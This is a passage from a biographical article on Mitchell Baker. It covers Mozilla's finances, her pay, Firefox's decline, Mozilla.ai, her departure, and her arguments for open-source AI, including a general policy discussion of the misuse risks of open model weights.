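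| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties, mostly from search companies | $510.4 million | $494.9 million |
| Subscriptions and advertising | $75.7 million | $64.8 million |
| Interest, dividends and investment gains or losses | −$9.7 million | $71.4 million |
| Total revenue, including smaller items | $593.5 million | $653.0 million |
| Expenses before income tax | $425.2 million | $496.7 million |

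Total revenue rose by a tenth in 2023, but only because Mozilla's investments did well. Income from subscriptions and advertising fell by 14 percent, to about a tenth of total revenue. Royalties also fell, and were already below the $527.6 million that the Mozilla Foundation reported for 2021.

Google supplied about 85 percent of Mozilla's revenue in 2006. Royalties were 86 percent of revenue in 2022 and 76 percent in 2023. Mozilla has contracts with several search companies, so the royalty percentages are an upper limit on Google's share. After three years of Baker's plan, most of Mozilla's revenue still came from search payments.

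In its latest annual report, Mozilla reported $658.5 million in "Firefox related income" for 2024. That category does not match any line in the table, so the figure does not show whether revenue from search or the newer products grew. Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million in 2026, roughly 80 percent of it on core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird.

Firefox became much less widely used over this period. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, a business history of Mozilla, puts Firefox's share of the browser market near 30 percent at its peak in 2009 and between 2.5 and 6 percent now, depending on the method. The range is probably wide partly because some counts include phones, where Firefox has few users. Mozilla claimed more than half a billion users in 2014, and its latest annual report gives about 200 million monthly users for Firefox. If the two counts are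 comparable, Firefox has lost about 60 percent of its users since 2014.

### Baker's pay

The Corporation paid Baker, but the Foundation has to report the amount on its Form 990, the public tax return of a US nonprofit. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* page, which collects these returns. They are for calendar years and exclude other compensation of $27,000 to $58,000 a year.

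| Year | Baker's position | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Executive chair | $994,000 |
| 2015 | Executive chair | $977,382 |
| 2016 | Executive chair | $1,054,536 |
| 2017 | Executive chair | $2,294,667 |
| 2018 | Executive chair | $2,458,350 |
| 2019 | Executive chair, interim chief executive from December | $3,046,617 |
| 2020 | Interim chief executive, confirmed in April | $2,698,800 |
| 2021 | Chief executive and chair | $5,591,406 |
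| 2022 | Chief executive and chair | $6,903,089 |
| 2023 | Chief executive and chair | $6,223,660 |
| 2024 | Chief executive until February, then executive chair | $6,098,858 |

Baker was paid about $2.5 million in 2018 and over $6.9 million in 2022, as commonly reported. She was paid more than $3 million in 2019, though some accounts mistakenly give that figure for 2020.

Critics complain that Baker's pay rose while Firefox lost users and Mozilla laid off staff. This is true over the whole period, as she earned more than six times as much in 2022 as in 2016. Her pay doubled in 2017, when she was not chief executive, so the bigger job cannot explain that increase. It fell by 11 percent in 2020, the year of the layoffs, but doubled again in 2021. In 2023 Mozilla's spending on salaries and benefits was growing again, rising by 16 percent, while Baker's pay fell by 10 percent.

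*Building a team to fix the internet*, a statement from Mozilla board members, defends how the Corporation sets executive pay. The Corporation compares its pay with a mix of medium-sized technology companies, weighted at 70 percent, and nonprofits, weighted at 30 percent. It aims for the 75th percentile of this mix, a level higher than the pay for about three quarters of comparable jobs. Mozilla estimates that this is roughly the 60th percentile for technology companies alone. Those companies also pay their executives in shares, while the Corporation, which belongs to a nonprofit, can reward performance only with cash.

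The Foundation reverses the weights, which helps explain why it paid its executive director, Mark Surman, $337,714 in 2021, about a seventeenth of what Baker earned. The Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022) lists Baker as working one hour a week for the Foundation and 40 for the Corporation, so by Mozilla's reasoning her pay should be compared with pay at a technology company.

This is a reasonable explanation of why a browser company pays more than a charity, but a weaker answer to the critics, because it relies on what other companies pay and Mozilla did not explain which results had earned Baker her performance pay. Firefox's market share, which the public could see, was falling.

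Baker's pay increase made little difference to the layoffs. Her pay rose by $4.2 million between 2020 and 2022, enough to employ about 15 people at Mozilla's 2022 average of roughly $284,000 each in salary and benefits ($283.7 million for about 1,000 employees). The stronger objection is that it was unfair for Baker to be earning twice as much a year after she told 250 employees that Mozilla could not afford its old plans.

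### Responsibility for Firefox's decline

Much of Firefox's decline had causes outside Baker's control. Google launched Chrome in 2008, advertised it on its own search page and put it on most Android phones. Apple supplied Safari with every iPhone and for years required all other iPhone browsers to use Apple's engine. Most people keep the browser that comes with their device, and Mozilla had no successful device of its own. Most of the fall from the 2009 peak also came before Baker returned as chief executive.

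But Baker chaired the Foundation, the Corporation's only shareholder, for that entire period. She shares responsibility for the choice of chief executives, the decision to invest in phones and the long dependence on search money. The 2020 layoffs, the end of Mozilla's work on Servo and the push for new products were more directly her decisions. It is hard to know whether keeping Servo would have won back any users, since it was still experimental and Firefox already had a working engine.

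According to *Winifred Mitchell Baker*, a profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected her a member in 2022, Baker aimed as chief executive to make Firefox grow faster and to develop products. Firefox did not return to growth, and income from subscriptions and advertising was falling by her last full year.

She had more success with Mozilla's savings. Cash and investments grew from $834 million at the end of 2020 to $1.27 billion at the end of 2023, enough for about two and a half years of spending at the 2023 rate. Mozilla has since begun putting some of its money into open-source AI. It may also need the reserve for Firefox. *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (TechCentral.ie, August 2026) reported that Mozilla had warned it might have to leave the browser market if regulators banned Google's payments.

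## Open-source AI, resignation as chief executive and departure from Mozilla

In February 2023, a year before she stepped down as chief executive, Baker was considering how AI would affect Firefox. Microsoft had just added ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge, hoping to take users from Google. In Nilay Patel's *Erase browser history*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Baker said people were so used to Google's search pages that they went back to them even when Firefox offered something faster.

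Baker thought generative AI, which produces text or images on request, might change what people did online enough to make them try a new browser. This seemed much more likely to her than it had six months earlier. She thought Firefox would need some generative AI, but did not yet know how much, or for what. She also objected to Microsoft letting people move up the waiting list for the new Bing by making Edge their default browser. She asked why that was acceptable, since almost no other company could do it.

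She mentioned in passing that there was "a Mozilla AI organization". On March 22, Mozilla (2023) announced it as Mozilla.ai, a start-up with an initial investment of $30 million. In the announcement, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), Mark Surman, then the Foundation's executive director, wrote that he wanted the company to make it easy to build AI that is open and accountable and leaves people in control. It would start with tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and with recommendation systems that do not misinform people. Its first head was Moez Draief, who had worked on AI at two London universities and in industry.

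It is hard to tell how much Baker contributed to Mozilla.ai. She ran the Corporation and chaired the Foundation when Mozilla committed the money, but Surman, not Baker, presented the company to the public and joined its first board. The investment was less than 3 percent of the cash and investments Mozilla held at the end of 2023. By February 2025 Jane Silber was running Mozilla.ai while Mozilla looked for a permanent chief executive.

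### Resignation as chief executive

Baker stepped down as chief executive on February 8, 2024, and Laura Chambers took over on an interim basis. Chambers had been on the Mozilla board for three years and had worked at Airbnb, PayPal and eBay.

In her post for Mozilla, Baker wrote that she had been running the business while overseeing Mozilla's broader mission, and that each needed a full-time leader. She told Fortune that stepping down was her own decision (Brady, 2024, *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*). She said she felt urgency about the state of the internet and public trust. Her reasons for handing over to John Lilly in 2008 had been similar.

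Neither account suggests that the board pushed Baker out, although critics had long complained about her pay and Firefox's decline. Chambers praised the handover as a model of how to manage a succession, but Mozilla had no permanent successor ready. She had already ruled herself out of the permanent job because she planned to move back to Australia later that year. Baker expected Chambers to serve until the end of 2024, but she stayed for 22 months.

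After stepping down as chief executive, Baker was both chair of the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation and executive chair of the Corporation. Fortune reported that she would focus on AI and internet safety as the Foundation's chair, while Baker wrote that she was returning to her old position as executive chair of the Corporation. Surman also called her the Corporation's executive chair in the Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era*. The tax returns collected by ProPublica list her as the Foundation's chair in every year from 2014 to 2024, so the handover changed only her role at the Corporation.

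| Period | Baker at the Foundation | Baker at the Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to December 2019 | Chair | Chair, later executive chair |
| December 2019 to February 2024 | Chair | Chief executive, at first as interim |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Chair | Executive chair |

In her post, Baker wrote of going "back" to the role of chair of the Corporation's board, which implies that she did not hold it while she was chief executive. It is not clear who chaired the board in those years.

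As executive chair, she was to advise Chambers and the other managers. She also gave herself the larger tasks of speaking for Mozilla in public more consistently, especially on policy, open source and community, and of representing all of Mozilla's organisations as one body. The second task overlapped with the work of Surman, who was about to become the Foundation's full-time president and concentrate on holding those organisations together.

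In *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, an essay for Mozilla's 2024 annual report, Baker mentioned that she was on sabbatical and would remain so for part of 2025. She did not explain the sabbatical or hint that she might leave for good. She wanted Mozilla to do more for open-source AI, and to do it faster. Her pay hardly fell in 2024, though she was chief executive for less than six weeks of that year and on leave for some of it. Part of that pay may have been a reward for earlier work.

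### The case for open AI

Baker set out her views on AI most fully in her talk at FOSDEM in early February 2025. Her slogan was "FLOSS must win" (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software).

Baker found AI exciting as well as terrifying. She did not criticise people who opposed it, but she thought nobody could stop it. She had heard a prominent figure in Silicon Valley predict that everyone would have a personal AI that heard what they heard, remembered what they forgot and made connections between their ideas. She thought this was likely, and would welcome the extra brain power. But she argued that something so close to a person's own thinking should not belong to Microsoft, Google or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so people needed AI systems they could inspect, test, change and own.

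Baker's argument also depends on the belief that people can trust a system only if they can examine it or choose another. Someone without that belief could accept the premise and still prefer strict regulation of closed AI. The case for Firefox relied on the same belief, and Baker thought much of Mozilla's experience still applied.

That experience included some failures. Open-source developers had built good separate projects but had never made it easy for a small business to set up a website, so many businesses used Facebook instead. They also had not solved the problem of proving identity online, and people now log in to other sites with Facebook or Google accounts. Baker wanted AI developers to work together more closely. She had met many who were committed to openness but did not know how to run a community, and were astonished when strangers began contributing to their code.

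She also wanted better support for the people who maintain widely used open-source software, many of whom burn out, and new ways for governments to take part in open source. She gave the example of open-source medical records software, a field she was involved in. Governments that run health services use this software and have begun to contribute to it, but they are still working out how to behave as members of a community.

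### Does AI have to be expensive?

Baker had two answers to the objection that volunteers can write software on their own laptops but cannot pay for the computing power that large AI models need.

Baker's first point was that open source had never been cheap either. Linux took a decade of work, and she estimated that AOL had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Mozilla before it became independent. Developers could write code on laptops but could not build and test a finished browser on them.

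Her second answer was that the expense of AI was a choice. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that shared its research, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published nothing about the model's training data or design, as Computing's *Mozilla launches $30m startup for trustworthy AI* noted. Baker called it "so-called open AI". She argued that because billionaires had founded it, it was no accident that its technology was accessible only to people with vast amounts of money. She thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that another design was possible, because its models needed fewer resources.

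The history does not support this explanation very well. Google researchers invented the transformer, the basic design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017. DeepSeek also uses transformers, though it found ways to train and run them more cheaply. AI became expensive mainly because developers found that larger models trained on more data worked better. That would have favoured rich companies no matter who had founded OpenAI.

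Baker had a stronger case about the cost of running an existing model. After Meta's Llama model became available, outside programmers adapted it to run on laptops, phones and even the Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer. Mozilla contributed llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on any common operating system. But these programmers were using a model that Meta had paid to train, so open-source AI can be cheap for its users and still depend on a few wealthy companies for new models.

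Baker told the audience that Meta did not share the open-source movement's values in many areas, yet had given the movement its most important resource. She asked whether Meta was an ally, an enemy or something in between, but did not answer. DeepSeek raised a different problem. Its founder talked about openness much as people at FOSDEM did, but in the United States any discussion of a Chinese model quickly turned to national rivalry. She pointed out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had responded to DeepSeek by calling for American open source to win.

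### What counts as open AI

Baker considered the widely accepted definition of open-source software one of the main reasons for the movement's success. It allowed groups that disagreed about licences to give the public and lawmakers the same explanation. She expected the AI community to reach a similar agreement, though it might take years and require painful compromises like those she made over the MPL.

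The main dispute is about training data. A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, but they cannot read the weights like source code or repeat the original training without the data.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the code and weights and to describe the training data in detail, but not to release the data itself. Mozilla endorsed the definition. Baker said the reasoning was that developers were using almost no open data sets, so a stricter rule would have excluded nearly every model in use. She also called the opposite view, that an open model must include its data, "totally logical".

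An audience member then asked how anyone could call a model open if it remained a black box. Baker, who said she was speaking for herself and not Mozilla, hoped the OSI definition reflected only "a moment in time" and that the movement could eventually require more. She suggested testing whether someone else could reproduce the model, which would need the data as well as the code and weights.

This standard is stricter than the one Mozilla had endorsed, and neither of Baker's main examples meets it. She described DeepSeek as having "an MIT license across the board", referring to a very permissive software licence. DeepSeek had released weights under that licence, but not its training data. Meta also kept Llama's training data private, and its licence restricts who may use the model.

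Her test also has a drawback, because developers often train models on copyrighted or personal material that they have no right to publish, much as Netscape could not publish other companies' components in 1998. If the movement insisted on complete data, it would have a clear definition but fewer and probably weaker models. The questioner thought even complete data would be insufficient, because it would not show how the finished model reaches its answers.

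### Is open AI as safe as open software?

Baker recalled that in Mozilla's early years she repeatedly answered questions from people who assumed open software was less secure. She told them that outsiders could inspect the code, and that closed products had similar flaws their users could not see. She expected the same argument about AI and thought the open-source movement had plenty of practice at winning it. In the 2024 essay she wrote that closed AI was less trustworthy than closed software, and that the consequences were greater.

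The comparison works well for the ordinary software around a model but less well for the model itself. One reason is the audience member's objection in 2025: thousands of programmers can read a browser's code and find a mistake, but they learn very little from reading a model's weights. They can test the model and study it with special tools, but they cannot check it line by line.

Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem, and Baker did not discuss it in the talk. Mozilla can fix a security flaw in Firefox, and most users will install the new version because they want to be safe. But someone who wants an AI model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to install a safer version. Once that person has downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back. The person can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, at a small fraction of the original cost. A company that runs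 a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model.

These controls work only if the company uses them well, and outsiders have little way to check. Open weights let independent researchers study a model without its maker's permission. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk of release depends on what the model can do. Firefox's translation feature, which Baker cited as an example of private AI that runs on the user's own computer, adds almost no danger. Mozilla's experience with browser security is a poor guide for models that could give an attacker real help.

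Baker did see one security question as new, because governments had begun to treat AI models as strategic goods. She noted that the United States had recently added an exception for open model weights to its export rules, and she worried that open-source developers could get caught up in such rules, which they had little experience with.

### Departure and successors

On February 19, less than three weeks after the talk, Mozilla (2025) announced new chairs for three of its boards. Surman wrote in the post that "with these changes" Baker's time as chair and as a member of the Foundation and Corporation boards was over. He thanked her warmly but did not explain why she was leaving, and the post included no statement from her. The Verge's *Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker leaves the company's board* gave no reason either.

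Surman presented the new appointments as part of a renewal that had started in 2022. New members made up 40 percent of the boards, and Mozilla needed new sources of income as well as a stronger Firefox. This may be the whole explanation, but it leaves open whether Baker chose to go. A few months earlier she had written as though she would return from her sabbatical. She also had less to return to, because the same post created a council of the heads of Mozilla's organisations, chaired by Surman, to coordinate their work. Baker had taken on much the same task a year before.

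Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, succeeded Baker as chair of the Foundation. Kerry Cooper, a former executive at Walmart.com, became chair of the Corporation. Raffi Krikorian, who had worked at Twitter and Uber, became chair of Mozilla.ai.

The Corporation got a permanent chief executive in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) reported that Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the general manager of Firefox, would take over from Chambers, who returned to the Corporation's board. Enzor-DeMeo had joined Mozilla only in 2024, after managing products at property and mortgage companies. Mozilla still lists him as chief executive, with Surman as president of Mozilla as a whole and Krikorian now its chief technology officer.

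The Mozilla Foundation's *Board* page lists Baker as a former member. None of the five people on the board in August 2005 is still a member.

Surman (2026) continued to make the case for open-source AI in *Mozilla President*, a Fortune article arguing that middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were building an alternative to AI controlled by a few laboratories. Baker had told the FOSDEM audience that governments and public money would have to play a part, but that the movement still had to work out how.
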